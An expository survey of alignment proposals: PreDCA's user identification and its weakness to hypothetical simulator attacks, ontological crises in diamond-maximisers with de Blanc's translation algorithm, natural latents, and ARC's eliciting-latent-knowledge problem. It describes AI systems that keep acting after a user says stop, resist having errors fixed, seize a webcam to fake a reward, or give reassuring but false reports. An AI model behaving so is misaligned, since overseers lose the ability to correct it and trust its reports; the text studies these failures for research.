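Suppose a shopper chooses forty times between a red and a green fruit, placed at random on the left or right, and always takes the red one. A policy that picks sides at random would match all her choices with probability $2^{-40}$, so $g$ is 40 both for "take the red one" and for a list of the sides she chose. But the list takes about 40 bits to write down, while "take the red one" might take 10. The list therefore has a net score of 0 and the preference for red a net score of 30, which makes the preference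 about a billion times as probable. The exact figure depends on the description language. Changing the language shifts every $K(U)$ by at most a constant, but in a case this small the constant could exceed the 30 bits.

The choice of $\xi$ also matters, because people make mistakes. If $\xi$ treats all sequences of actions as equally likely, the score for "behave exactly like this brain" rises with every action the person takes, while the brain's description length stays fixed. After enough actions, this useless utility function would beat the correct one, which loses a little whenever the person makes a mistake. Kosoy and Appel suggest a $\xi$ that favours simple policies. A policy that takes $k$ bits to describe then has a probability of roughly $2^{-k}$ or more, so "behave exactly like this brain" can never score much above the brain's description length.

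The score depends only on what a program does, so it remains well defined when the system starts to model the shopper as atoms. This eases the tension in the MIRI agenda between an accurate model of the operator and one from which preferences are easy to read. But the score is hard to compute, because it requires a search over all utility functions and a comparison with all policies.

### From precursors to a user

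An agent H is a precursor of the AI if H could have followed some policy that would have prevented the AI's code from ever running. This includes many agents besides the people who built it, such as a cat that could have gnawed through the power cable or distant aliens who could have invaded long ago.

The definition has a technical gap when a hypothesis makes it certain that H builds the AI. "H does not build it" then contradicts the hypothesis, and the theory's method for handling counterfactuals no longer works. Kosoy's fix is to also consider vaguer versions of the hypothesis that are not much more complicated to describe, in the hope that some of them leave open whether H builds the AI.

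The system then classifies each precursor as benign if it is human, irrelevant if it is an animal or an earlier AI, and malign if it is anything else. It discards any hypothesis that contains a malign precursor.

In Kosoy's first sketch, the AI then served an aggregate of all human precursors. To single out the user, she added a measure of causal closeness. If the AI takes a random action shortly after it starts, its influence on H is the mutual information between that action and H's observations, which is the number of bits the observations reveal about the action. H's influence on the AI is measured in the same way, using a random action by H and the AI's observations. The user should be the precursor who is soonest to have both been influenced by the AI and influenced it in return, or the one for whom this two-way influence carries the most information by a suitable fixed time.

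Suppose a programmer starts the consultant's booking assistant at nine on a Monday morning. A passer-by in the corridor can see the screen through a glass wall and could have walked in and pulled the plug. The consultant lives in another city and signs up on Thursday. At the start, the program could display any of 16 symbols, which amounts to 4 bits. The programmer can read the symbol and reply with any of 16 keys. The passer-by can make out only whether the screen is blue or green, and can knock on the glass or not. If the system considers the first ten seconds, it finds:

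| Agent | Could have stopped the program? | Information from program to agent | Information from agent to program | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | Yes | 4 bits | 4 bits | User |
| Passer-by | Yes | 1 bit | 1 bit | Precursor, but not the user |
| Consultant | Yes, by travelling there beforehand | 0 bits | 0 bits | Precursor, but not the user |

All three are human, so classification removes none of them. The consultant is a precursor only because she was alive before Monday and could have followed a policy that took her to the machine. A customer born after the launch would not be a precursor. Whether a customer is a precursor doesn't change the result, because a customer who arrives on Thursday cannot complete the loop in the first ten seconds.

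The system then looks for the utility function that best explains the programmer's behaviour. If the programmer wants travellers to arrive cheaply and on time, the consultant will be happy with her tickets. If the programmer wants commission from hotels, the assistant will sell the consultant upgrades, even though it has correctly identified the programmer as its user. PreDCA therefore suits a system that is meant to serve whoever switches it on. It would protect such a system from the café stranger, because his typing on Thursday comes too late to make him the user. But if he had been at the programmer's keyboard on Monday morning, the system would have served him from then on.

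When several hypotheses remain, the system may identify different users or utility functions in them. Kosoy suggests either rescaling the utility functions and combining them, or choosing what to do by a vote among the hypotheses, with each hypothesis weighted by its prior probability.

Since the user is a precursor, the system uses her preferences as they were before it existed. Kosoy argues that it therefore gains nothing by manipulating her, because changing her now would not change her earlier utility function. This deals with the incentive that worried Soares. The drawback is that if she later changes her mind without being manipulated, the change counts only as far as her earlier preferences gave weight to such changes.

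### When a simulator passes for the user

No data can distinguish between some hypotheses about the user. Suppose the AI considers the hypothesis that it is running in an exact simulation of our world, built by a being in another universe. This hypothesis predicts the same observations as the truth. The being is a precursor, because it could have chosen not to run the simulation, and if the AI mistakes it for the user, the AI will serve it. This can happen even if the being doesn't exist, as long as the AI takes the hypothesis seriously. The hypothesized simulation may also depart from our world at one moment, chosen to make the AI do something irreversible in the being's favour.

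Ordinary learning agents are especially vulnerable because a simulator can feed them their observations directly. The simulation hypothesis therefore needs much simpler bridge rules than the true hypothesis, so a preference for simplicity favours the attacker. Kosoy and Appel argue that physicalism removes most of this advantage because its hypotheses need no bridge rules, but they accept that such attacks remain possible.

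PreDCA's original defence was the classifier, which was meant to recognise the being as malign and discard the hypothesis. In 2022 Kosoy wrote that she had no concrete plan for building a good enough one, because it would need knowledge from outside computer science, such as a rough model of the human brain. Martín Soto, who summarised and critiqued PreDCA that year, doubted that a rough model would be enough. The attackers are hypothetical, so they can be as humanlike as the AI's search through hypotheses allows, and a classifier would have to be extremely precise to catch them all.

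Kosoy replied that she no longer thought a model of human cognition was necessary. In her revised version, every agent whose causal loop with the AI is tighter than some threshold counts as a user, and the system discards any hypothesis with no user or with more than one. A simulator that watches the AI closely would appear alongside the real user, and the system would discard the hypothesis because it had two. (The rule has a cost of its own. If the programmer shared her keyboard with a colleague, the true hypothesis would also have two users.)

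Soto answered that a simulator might slow down the simulated user's side of the loop until only the simulator was inside the threshold. Kosoy replied that the simulation has to match what the AI observes or the evidence will refute it, so it has to compute both the AI responding to the user and the user responding to the AI. Soto pointed out that the AI is never certain of every microscopic detail, which leaves room for small delays. Kosoy thought a small delay would still leave the user inside the threshold. She was more worried about a simulation with only a rough sketch of the user. If the sketch is too crude to count as an agent, the simulator becomes the only user and the system keeps the hypothesis. She suggested that the theory might need a definition of a coarse-grained agent.

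She also hopes for a theorem that would make the classifier unnecessary. It would resemble Robert Aumann's result that rational people who start from the same beliefs cannot agree to disagree. If the AI and its user live in the same universe, see nearly the same things, and start from similar assumptions, they should reach compatible beliefs. The AI could then believe that it served a simulator only if its user had reason to believe the same. Kosoy has not proved this, and she notes that the theorem may also require the AI and the user to have similar utility functions, in which case it would assume what PreDCA is supposed to achieve.

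Soto doubted that any human-made procedure could remove every attack from such a large space of hypotheses. Kosoy compared the problem to cryptography, where some protocols resist every possible attack as long as their assumptions hold. She makes the same comparison in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) and adds that a provably secure protocol does not help someone whose password is their birthday.

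### Objections to the theory underneath

Soto also argued that the test for running programs actually finds programs whose outputs the universe contains information about, whether or not they are running. Suppose one program looks for a contradiction in a formal theory, another tries to show the theory is consistent, and only the first is running. If one succeeds, the other must fail. Imagining a different output for the second therefore means imagining a different output for the first, and so a different world, which leads the test to count both as running.

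Kosoy accepts this consequence. If a program is an uploaded human and another program is known to be functionally equivalent, she would call the second an uploaded human too. Soto then imagined a simulated room in which a computer gives a person an electric shock if it finds the contradiction, and the program reports whether the person screamed. This report gives the same information as a plain mathematical search, but Kosoy says that running the search does not create a person in pain. If the room were simulated, the world would also contain information about everything else the person did, and the test would detect those computations, but the plain search leaves no trace of them. Her answer seems right for this case, and it also shows that the system has to find a great many of a person's computations in the world before it can conclude that the person is there.

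A restriction on utility functions causes more trouble. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, running more programs can never make the universe worse. The destruction of everything is therefore always the worst outcome, and adding another world can never be bad. Many people think some lives are worse than no life, so their preferences do not fit this restriction. When a reader asked how the framework could then model humans, Kosoy replied that she did not know. She suggested that humans might not be perfect physicalists, that the formalism might be wrong, or that perhaps people should accept the strange conclusion. She and Appel also argued that the practical damage might be small, since an AI with this flaw would go wrong mainly when choosing between total destruction and something worse, or when it could create separate worlds, some of them bad. She later noted that there do seem to be ways to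 avoid the restriction. Soto had expected that any real solution would need a theoretical breakthrough.

He was also uneasy about fixing an AI's goals by the preferences of a few people at one moment. Their utility functions would probably leave many decisions to future generations, but they would also contain the quirks of their time, which the AI might preserve. Kosoy does not consider this kind of lock-in a meaningful concern, because if someone cares about humanity's future development, that is already part of her preferences, and an AI that follows them will take it into account. This reply depends on the AI inferring her preferences accurately. If it mistakes one of the programmer's habits for something she values, her later corrections can change its estimate of her Monday preferences only by serving as evidence about them.

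Kosoy lists reduced deference among PreDCA's weaknesses. Once the system is confident that it has found its user, it will defer to the user only as far as the inferred utility function requires. If the user tells it to stop and it calculates that the user would be better off if it continued, it may continue. Kosoy thinks the idea of an AI that accepts correction is so poorly specified that a finished theory might show there was no real problem to solve. She also thinks that good tools for inspecting the system's reasoning would reduce the danger. Such tools would help most before the system starts, because once it is running it may have reason to prevent anyone from fixing the errors they reveal.

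### Physicalist Superimitation and later work

By 2023 Kosoy had renamed the proposal Physicalist Superimitation. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes it as a hypothetical protocol that should reliably learn a user's values and act on them. The article also lists unsolved problems the protocol depends on, including how to tell which physical systems are agents and how an agent can reason this way with realistic computing power. Kosoy was fairly optimistic about the approach but wrote that most of the work remained to be done.

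Part of the article concerns users who make mistakes. Kosoy thinks that human irrationality comes mainly from noise and limits on information and computing power, and that it does not show that people lack a utility function. She studies "metacognitive" agents, which can run programs on an internal computer and learn from the results, and suggests that this model may also describe conscious human reasoning. If it does, a system could separate what a person wants from the errors they make because they have no time to think.

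Research since then has mostly been about the mathematics of learning. In April 2025 Kosoy announced a paper on infra-Bayesian decision-estimation theory, with Appel as first author. It studies how well an agent can learn to make decisions when each of its models gives a convex set of probability distributions for every decision. Kosoy has also recently defined "ambiguous online learning", in which a learner may give several answers at once. Such results could eventually show how much data a physicalist agent needs, but they do not provide a way to identify the user.

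Kosoy has more recently discussed "computational superimitation", which appears to develop the proposal further. She hopes to eventually build a superintelligent AI based on it, but only after much more theoretical work and tests on scaled-down models, which researchers would examine with tools derived from the same theory. No one has yet tested PreDCA or either of its successors experimentally.

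## Training a system to make diamonds when its physics changes

PreDCA recognises its user by her actions, but diamonds don't act, so a system meant to make them has to find them in its world model some other way. Alignment researchers often use this example because the goal is easy to state. Diamond consists of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms, and nobody has to define happiness or decide whose interests count. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on an AI alignment website that Eliezer Yudkowsky started, also assumes the system has unlimited computing power. The remaining difficulty is to say what "diamond" refers to, and researchers who can't do that probably can't do it for the more complicated things people value.

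### A count that comes to zero

Suppose some programmers know about atoms but not what is inside them. Their system's world model is a list of atoms. Each entry gives the atom's element, with 6 standing for carbon, and the atoms it is bonded to. The system rates an outcome by counting the entries marked 6 that are bonded to exactly four others marked 6.

The system then does some experiments, discovers protons, neutrons and electrons, and replaces its model with a list of those particles and their positions. The new list has no entries of type 6, so the count is zero for every plan the system considers, even if there is a large diamond on the laboratory bench. This happens whether the programmers wrote the counting rule or the system learned it from labelled examples, because a learned rule would also expect a list of atoms as its input. Peter de Blanc named this an ontological crisis in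 *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011).

A system that rates all plans equally might seem harmless. But a careful learner rarely gives its old theory a probability of exactly zero. If it still gives atomic physics a small probability $p$, the expected utility of a plan $a$ is

$$EU(a) = (1-p) \times 0 + p \times E[\text{diamond} \mid \text{atomic physics}, a]$$

The factor $p$ is the same for every plan, so it doesn't affect which plan is best. Even when $p$ is one in a trillion, the system makes the same choices as it would if it were certain of atomic physics, so in effect it ignores the world it almost certainly lives in.

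### Pictures of diamonds and other attempted fixes

A designer might reward the system for what its camera shows, because the camera's pixels mean the same thing whatever physics turns out to be. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, avoids ontological crises in roughly this way, by maximising a reward signal that arrives as one of its inputs. But a picture of a diamond is much easier to produce than a diamond, and Arbital predicts that such a system would build a second machine to take over the webcam and show the system pictures. Soares's case of the friend in hiding involves the same failure, and de Blanc rejects rewards of this kind for the same reason.

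The designer could instead look for diamonds inside AIXI's hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a computer program that predicts the agent's inputs, and a program that predicts them well presumably represents diamonds somewhere. Unfortunately, every program can use its own format. In Arbital's most extreme example, a program makes its predictions by simulating a universe whose inhabitants have worked out what the camera will show. Any record of real diamonds would then be somewhere in the thoughts of simulated beings. (Researchers who look for concepts in trained neural networks face a more tractable version of this, since they can at least run experiments on the network.)

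Arbital next considers restricting the hypotheses to universes made of classical atoms, so that there are always atoms for the rule to count. This fails when the system finds evidence of nuclei, because no permitted universe contains them. The simplest remaining explanation is a gigantic computer, built out of classical atoms, that simulates nuclear physics and feeds the results to the camera. The system will then try to make diamonds in the universe outside the computer, and Arbital does not claim to know what that would look like to us.

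Common sense suggests a simpler solution. A carbon atom was a nucleus with six protons all along, so the system should count those. The Arbital article calls the task of getting a system to do this utility rebinding, and says that nobody has a candidate formula for it. A programmer who already knows nuclear physics can write the new definition by hand, but they will have to write another after the next discovery.

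Redefining the goal also requires new decisions. Most carbon nuclei have six neutrons, but carbon-14 has eight. Whether carbon-14 counts as the kind of carbon that goes into valuable diamonds is a question the old model could not express, and the answer depends on the purpose of the goal. Arbital compares this to asking how much chimpanzees matter. Someone who has met only people and rocks can easily overlook that question until they learn that minds have parts and that a chimpanzee's mind has many of the same parts as a person's, which makes the question hard to avoid.

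To ask its programmers for help, the system would first have to find them. If its instructions describe programmers in terms of carbon atoms and its new model contains only quantum fields, the crisis also prevents the system from identifying the people who were supposed to help resolve it.

Hypotheses in a form that people can search, such as causal models, are more promising, according to Arbital. A program could then look for diamond by its structure, or for whatever caused a set of labelled pictures of diamonds. But the pictures have many causes, including the light and the photographer as well as the stone. If several candidates fit and lead to different plans, the article advises asking the programmers, which brings back the problem of finding the programmers.

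A system is likely to find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers anything new about what they are made of. A counting rule tied to the old representation would fail then too.

In the comments under the article, an unsigned reader objects that the problem may come from the choice of example. Because diamond is so easy to define, people are tempted to write the definition into the model, which everyone agrees doesn't work. The reader argues that a system that learned from experience what "programmer" means could relearn it the same way after its physics changed. The objection seems right about hand-written links, and it suggests that a system that learned the word "diamond" from ordinary language would be less likely to lose its meaning. But a system can relearn only what its data determine, and labelled pictures fit "diamond" and "picture of a diamond" equally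 well. The same reader accepts that getting an agent to care about things in the outside world is a real problem.

### De Blanc's translation between models

De Blanc, then at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), proposed the first algorithm for carrying a goal from one model to another. It applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state with some probability, and the agent's sensors give a reading that depends on that state. The possible actions and readings stay the same when the model changes.

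1. Write the old model as a set of matrices. For each action $x$, the matrix $T_0^x$ gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state, and $A_0$ gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. Write the new model as $T_1^x$ and $A_1$ in the same way.
2. Choose two maps at random. The map $\phi$ turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and $\psi$ turns each old state into a distribution over new ones.
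3. Use the old model to predict the new one. Start in a new state, translate it with $\phi$, apply an action in the old model, and translate the result back with $\psi$. Compare this with what the new model predicts directly. Then use the new model to predict the old one, and compare the sensor readings too.
4. Add up all the discrepancies.
5. Adjust the maps a little at a time, keeping changes that lower the total, until no small change helps. This is hill-climbing. Repeat it from other random starting points and keep the best result.
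6. Give each new state the average utility of the old states that $\phi$ maps it to.

The quantity to minimise is

$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \psi)$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution predicts another, added up over all starting states. Where the true result is certain and the prediction gave it probability $q$, the divergence is $\log_2(1/q)$ bits. It is zero for a perfect prediction and infinite if the prediction gave the true result no chance at all. (De Blanc writes $\phi^{-1}$ for $\psi$, although it need not be a true inverse. The sensor terms here follow his verbal description, because the printed ones multiply matrices whose sizes do not match.)

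The last step, in symbols, is

$$U_1(s) = \sum_o \phi(o \mid s)\, U_0(o)$$

where $s$ is a new state and $o$ runs over the old ones.

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor of four squares and then discovers that there are five. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. The best of ten runs mapped each end to the corresponding end, which preserved the goal. It mapped the middle of the five squares almost evenly to the second old square (probability 0.503) and the third (0.496). An agent that had wanted to stand on the third of the four squares would therefore give the fourth of the five a utility of 1 and the middle one about a half, which seems a reasonable compromise.

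### From two states to four

A smaller case can be solved by hand. The old model has a lump of carbon that is either diamond or graphite. Pressing makes it diamond and heating makes it graphite. In the new model, the carbon is also either carbon-12 or carbon-14. Neither action changes the isotope, and the camera can't detect it.

| Model | State | After pressing | After heating | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
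| Old | Diamond | Diamond | Graphite | Sparkle |
| Old | Graphite | Diamond | Graphite | Dull |
| New | Diamond-12 | Diamond-12 | Graphite-12 | Sparkle |
| New | Diamond-14 | Diamond-14 | Graphite-14 | Sparkle |
| New | Graphite-12 | Diamond-12 | Graphite-12 | Dull |
| New | Graphite-14 | Diamond-14 | Graphite-14 | Dull |

Let $\phi$ map both kinds of diamond to diamond and both kinds of graphite to graphite. Let $\psi$ map diamond to diamond-12 or diamond-14 with probability one half each, and do the same for graphite:

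$$\phi = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \psi = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The sensor terms are zero, because every state has the same camera reading as its translation. The new model also predicts the old one perfectly. Translating diamond into either isotope, heating it and translating back always gives graphite.

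Translating in the other direction loses some information. If we start with graphite-14 and press it, the old model turns graphite into diamond, and $\psi$ translates that into diamond-12 or diamond-14 with equal probability. The new model gives diamond-14 with certainty, so the divergence is $\log_2(1/0.5) = 1$ bit. The other three starting states also contribute 1 bit each, making 4 bits for pressing. Heating adds another 4, for a total of 8 bits.

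No other pair of maps does as well. Pressing always leads to diamond in the old model, so the translated prediction is the same for every starting state and has to allow for both isotopes. If $\psi$ assigned carbon-12 a probability of 0.9, two of the starting states would contribute 0.15 bits each and the other two 3.32 bits each, raising the total for pressing from 4 bits to about 6.9.

If diamond had a utility of 1 and graphite 0, the new utilities are 1 for both diamond-12 and diamond-14, and 0 for both kinds of graphite. A plan that leads to diamond-12 with probability 0.2, to diamond-14 with probability 0.3 and otherwise to graphite is therefore worth 0.5. The 8 bits measure what the old model can't represent about isotopes, which doesn't affect the goal.

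The algorithm therefore counts carbon-14 in full, because it looks and behaves like the other carbon in everything these models describe. Whether that is right depends on why somebody wanted diamonds. Carbon-14 is radioactive, and over thousands of years a diamond made of it would turn largely into nitrogen. A worse problem is that the matrices would be exactly the same if "carbon-14" were some other mineral that sparkled when pressed and went dull when heated, so the algorithm would count that mineral in full as diamond.

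### When the best map is wrong or missing

Now suppose there is no camera and, instead of the two actions, there is a single one that turns diamond into graphite and graphite into diamond. Six different maps then tie for the lowest possible score, 4 bits. Each gives utility to a different pair of the four states, and together they cover every possible pair. One gives utility to both kinds of diamond, another to both kinds of graphite, and a third to carbon-12 diamond and carbon-14 graphite.

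This happens because, without the camera, the two old states differ only in their names, and de Blanc requires the map to ignore names. That requirement is reasonable because the labels inside a learned model may be arbitrary. But the programmer's preference for diamond was attached to one of those labels, and the model's structure doesn't show which state had that label. If the camera is restored, only the correct map is optimal.

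The algorithm fails in a different way if the laboratory has always had a Geiger counter that has never clicked, and the old model gives clicks a probability of zero. Suppose the new model predicts that carbon-14 will make it click. No mixture of old states can produce a click, so every map has an infinite score and the algorithm has no basis for choosing one. The designer could give every reading a tiny probability in the old model, but those made-up numbers might then influence the choice of map. Such cases are not unusual, since physicists often give up a theory after seeing something it ruled out.

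Even where a single best map exists, the search may miss it. In the corridor, hill-climbing got stuck at several different local optima, so de Blanc needed ten runs. He describes the method as ad hoc and impractical for large models, and says he wants to open the subject, not settle it.

### Several problems of unequal difficulty

These failures are different enough that a single algorithm may not be the right way to deal with all of them. Rao Pärnpuu, in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a master's thesis in philosophy at the University of Tartu, argues that "ontology identification" is an umbrella term for several problems that need different methods.

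One group concerns how finely a model divides the world. In the easiest cases, a bridge law connects a term in one theory to a term in the other. If heat is the motion of molecules, a goal about heat becomes a goal about molecular motion. Translating a goal is harder when many different things at one level can realise the same thing at another, as when humans and chimpanzees both feel pain but have different brains. Carbon, which has several isotopes, is a mild example. The hardest cases involve incommensurable theories, which lack the common terms that a translation would need.

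In another group of cases, the level of detail stays the same but the context changes. A pointing finger is harmless in one culture and an insult in another, so a robot that moves between them has to reconsider the gesture even though its physics hasn't changed. Pärnpuu treats two further cases separately. In one, a system fulfils a rigid goal in a disastrous way, for example by putting everyone on a dopamine drip to make them happy. In the other, the goal has no object, as when someone asks a system to find his sister and he doesn't have one.

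Pärnpuu leaves open whether a unified solution exists and recommends starting with the easy cases. This is sensible advice for researchers, but it helps a system less, because the system has to detect that its case has a bridge law before it can apply one. De Blanc's algorithm returned the same map for an isotope and for an unrelated mineral, and its score was no worse for the mineral.

### Wanting things that exist only in one's own model

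The man with no sister is an example of a more general difficulty. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) extends it from a system that revises its own world model to one that tries to serve somebody else. The person's goals are about things in her world model, which differs from the system's.

Wentworth assumes an ideal person, with consistent beliefs and a utility function, to show that the problem doesn't come from human error. Almost everything this person cares about is a latent variable, something she infers and never observes directly. Her eyes receive light, and from it she infers trees, cars and other people's moods. She wants her friends to be happy, not just to look happy to her. So her utility depends on the true values of variables that initially exist only in her model.

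Suppose a person cares about the happiness of ghosts. If the system plans with her world model, it will act on false beliefs. If it plans with its own, more accurate model, it will find nothing that corresponds to a ghost, and her utility function will be missing an input. Wentworth asks which things in the world, if any, the variables in a person's model correspond to, and what "correspond" should mean.

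More data of the usual kinds wouldn't settle what a system's operator values. The system might show her pictures from various possible worlds and ask her to rank them. In some of those worlds a massacre is taking place, but she notices only when the pictures include news reports of mass graves. The system may conclude that she objects to the coverage. If it asks her to rank its possible actions instead, she has to predict the consequences of each, and some may involve things that her model of the world can't represent, just as a medieval model couldn't have represented genetic engineering. Watching what she does won't reveal how much she cares about strangers whom her choices never affect.

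Some variables clearly do refer to something, though. Someone who examines one tree learns something about other trees, and an alien with very different concepts could discover the same regularity. Wentworth suggests that such predictive patterns are not just a feature of one person's model.

### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and David Lorell turn that suggestion into a theorem. Alice and Bob each have a model of the same environment. They agree on the probabilities of two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different latent variables. The theorem gives conditions under which Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever variable he uses.

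Suppose a stone is either diamond or glass, with equal probability. Someone breaks it in two and sends one piece to each of two laboratories. Each laboratory records whether its piece scratches sapphire, which diamond does and glass doesn't, and when its parcel arrived. The two records are $X_1$ and $X_2$. Alice explains them with a variable $\Lambda$, the material of the stone. $\Lambda$ meets two conditions.

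- **Mediation.** Given $\Lambda$, the two records are independent: $P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$. Once Alice knows the material, the first record tells her nothing more about the second.
- **Redundancy.** Either record on its own determines $\Lambda$. In symbols, $H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0$, where $H$ is the uncertainty that remains, in bits.

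A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Bob, who knows about nuclei, might use a variable that describes how the particles in the stone are arranged. Wentworth and Lorell require only that this variable meet the mediation condition. If it did not determine whether the stone was diamond, the result of the first scratch test would still help Bob predict the second, and the two records would not be independent given the variable. There must therefore be a function that maps each value of Bob's variable to "diamond" or "glass".

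Alice has this guarantee only if her variable meets the redundancy condition, which says that each record alone must determine the variable. Bob could use the whole first record as his latent variable, because the two records are independent once the first is known. Alice's variable would then be a function of his only if the first record determined it. Bob could also use the second record, so that record must determine Alice's variable too.

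Real tests are sometimes wrong, and the theorem allows for this. Once Bob's variable is known, the remaining uncertainty about Alice's is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. If each laboratory does one scratch test that is wrong 10 per cent of the time, each record leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the material. The theorem then guarantees only that Bob's variable leaves at most 0.94 bits of the original 1 bit of uncertainty, which is nearly worthless. With nine independent tests on each chip, the bound falls to about 0.01 bits. Wentworth and Lorell work through a similar case with two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin of unknown bias. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first, so knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

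Their best physical example is the temperature of a gas. Any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to determine it, and once it is known, distant chunks carry almost no further information about each other. An earlier post, *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, applies the idea to kinds of things, using large random sets of dogs as an example. Each set shows nearly the same general features of dogs, and once those features are known, the sets are roughly independent. Large random samples of diamonds should work the same way.

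For the diamond maker, this theorem is an advance on de Blanc's algorithm. The algorithm returns the best map it can find, whereas the theorem gives conditions under which a translation must exist. If the atomic concept of diamond is a natural latent over some pair of observations, then any later physics that makes the same predictions about those observations, and fully explains how they are related, contains enough information to recover the concept.

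### Limits of the guarantee

The theorem guarantees that a function from Bob's variable to Alice's exists but gives no method for finding it inside a model whose format nobody understands. It also assumes that Alice and Bob can agree on how to divide what they observe into $X_1$ and $X_2$. Many pairs of observations have no natural latent at all. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be read off either observation and accounts for everything they have in common.

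The 2025 theorem tolerates errors in mediation and redundancy, but it requires both models to make exactly the same predictions about the observations. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) describes two models whose predictions are almost identical but whose natural latents are very different. One latent contains many bits of information about the observations and the other contains none, even though each satisfies the conditions very precisely in its own model. Two physical theories rarely agree exactly, and people usually adopt a new one because it predicts something different.

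One commenter on the 2024 post doubted that the counterexample matters in practice, because two agents trained on somewhat different data might not differ in that particular way. The commenter may be right, but that depends on how real learners differ, which the theorem can't establish.

Another complaint is that the theory has too few worked cases. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a June 2026 post by someone who had been studying the subject, found the list of examples unsatisfactory and their links to the mathematics too loose. In *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth writes that researchers can learn a lot from natural latents about which information a high-level description must contain, but much less about how to represent it or what laws relate the variables. He still thinks natural latents are a major foothold, but by 2025 he was mainly looking for the next one.

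A commenter on that post raised an objection that matters more for value learning. Temperature is the same for any observer because it is a property of the gas. Concepts such as love and humour may depend on how human minds work, and an AI with a different kind of mind might have no use for them. The theorem would still apply if such a concept were a natural latent over something both parties could observe. Otherwise, the AI could predict everything it needs to without representing what the person cares about.

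## Asking a trained network whether the diamond is still in the vault

Natural latents can guarantee that a translation between two models exists, but someone still has to find it. One approach is to train a network to read another network's internal state and answer questions about it in ordinary language. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked whether any training method could make such answers reliably honest. They wrote the report at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research non-profit that Christiano founded. ARC's announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, which it calls closely related to ontology identification.

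The example is again a diamond, but this one already exists, and the AI system only has to guard it. Physics stays the same throughout.

### A predictor that represents more than the camera shows

The diamond sits in a building with so many locks, doors and other moving parts that no person knows how to work them together, and an AI system operates them instead. The system is built around a predictor, a network that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, another model learns to predict their ratings, and a search procedure looks for actions whose video will get a high rating.

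People can't follow the more complicated sequences of actions. One such sequence might let a thief put a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, then leave with the real one. The video looks perfect, so the search would not reject the plan. Arbital's machine that shows pictures to a webcam fails in the same way. But the network could hardly have predicted that the camera would keep showing a diamond unless its internal state represented the screen, so the information the owner needs is somewhere inside it.

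More cameras might help for a while, but a more capable search could defeat those too, and the owner would have to keep adding more. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest asking the network. The designer adds a second output, called the reporter, to the predictor. The reporter uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is no, the owner can reject the plan without understanding how it would fool the cameras.

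The reporter has to learn from examples, but nobody can label the complicated cases correctly. The obvious approach is to train it on cases where people are sure what happened, such as footage from when a weak AI ran the vault and any tampering was clumsy. The designer then hopes the reporter will also answer honestly in the complicated cases.

### Two reporters with the same loss

To see what the reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayesian networks, which are sets of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The human has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor may instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there.

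The desired reporter is the direct translator, which looks up the predictor's variables for the points above the pedestal and answers yes if they indicate a diamond there. The worrying alternative is the human simulator, which ignores those variables and uses only the predicted video and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

Let $z$ be the predictor's internal state, $t(z)$ the answer that this state represents, $v(z)$ the video (with the actions), and $h(v)$ the answer a person gives after watching $v$. The two reporters are

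$$r_D(z) = t(z), \qquad r_H(z) = h(v(z)).$$

Training minimises a loss, which can be as simple as the number of answers that differ from the labels $y_i$:

$$L(r) = \sum_i \mathbf{1}[\,r(z_i) \ne y_i\,], \qquad y_i = h(v(z_i))$$

With four made-up cases, the answers to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" are:

| Case | In training? | Truth | Human's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
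|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| A thief holds a photograph over the lens, with his thumb in shot | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| A thief puts up a flawless screen | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Both reporters match every label in the first three rows, so both have a loss of zero. They differ only in the last row, where the screen misleads the human. Adding that row to the training set would not help, because the same human would have to label it.

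Labelling mistakes favour the wrong reporter. Suppose another training video shows a conjuror swapping the diamond for a glass copy, and the labeller misses the swap and writes "yes". If the predictor represents the swap, the direct translator answers "no" and its loss rises to one, while the human simulator repeats the labeller's mistake and keeps its loss of zero. Even with perfect labels, the two reporters would have equal loss.

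The report leaves open which reporter training would produce. If training produces the human simulator, the owner's questions add no protection, because the reporter will also give reassuring answers about a plan that fools her through the video.

### Asking better-informed people

Christiano and colleagues test proposals in a game where a "builder" suggests a way to train the reporter and a "breaker" describes a possible situation, however unlikely, in which that method would fail. One coherent counterexample is enough to reject a proposal, because ARC wants methods that would still work on systems much more capable than today's.

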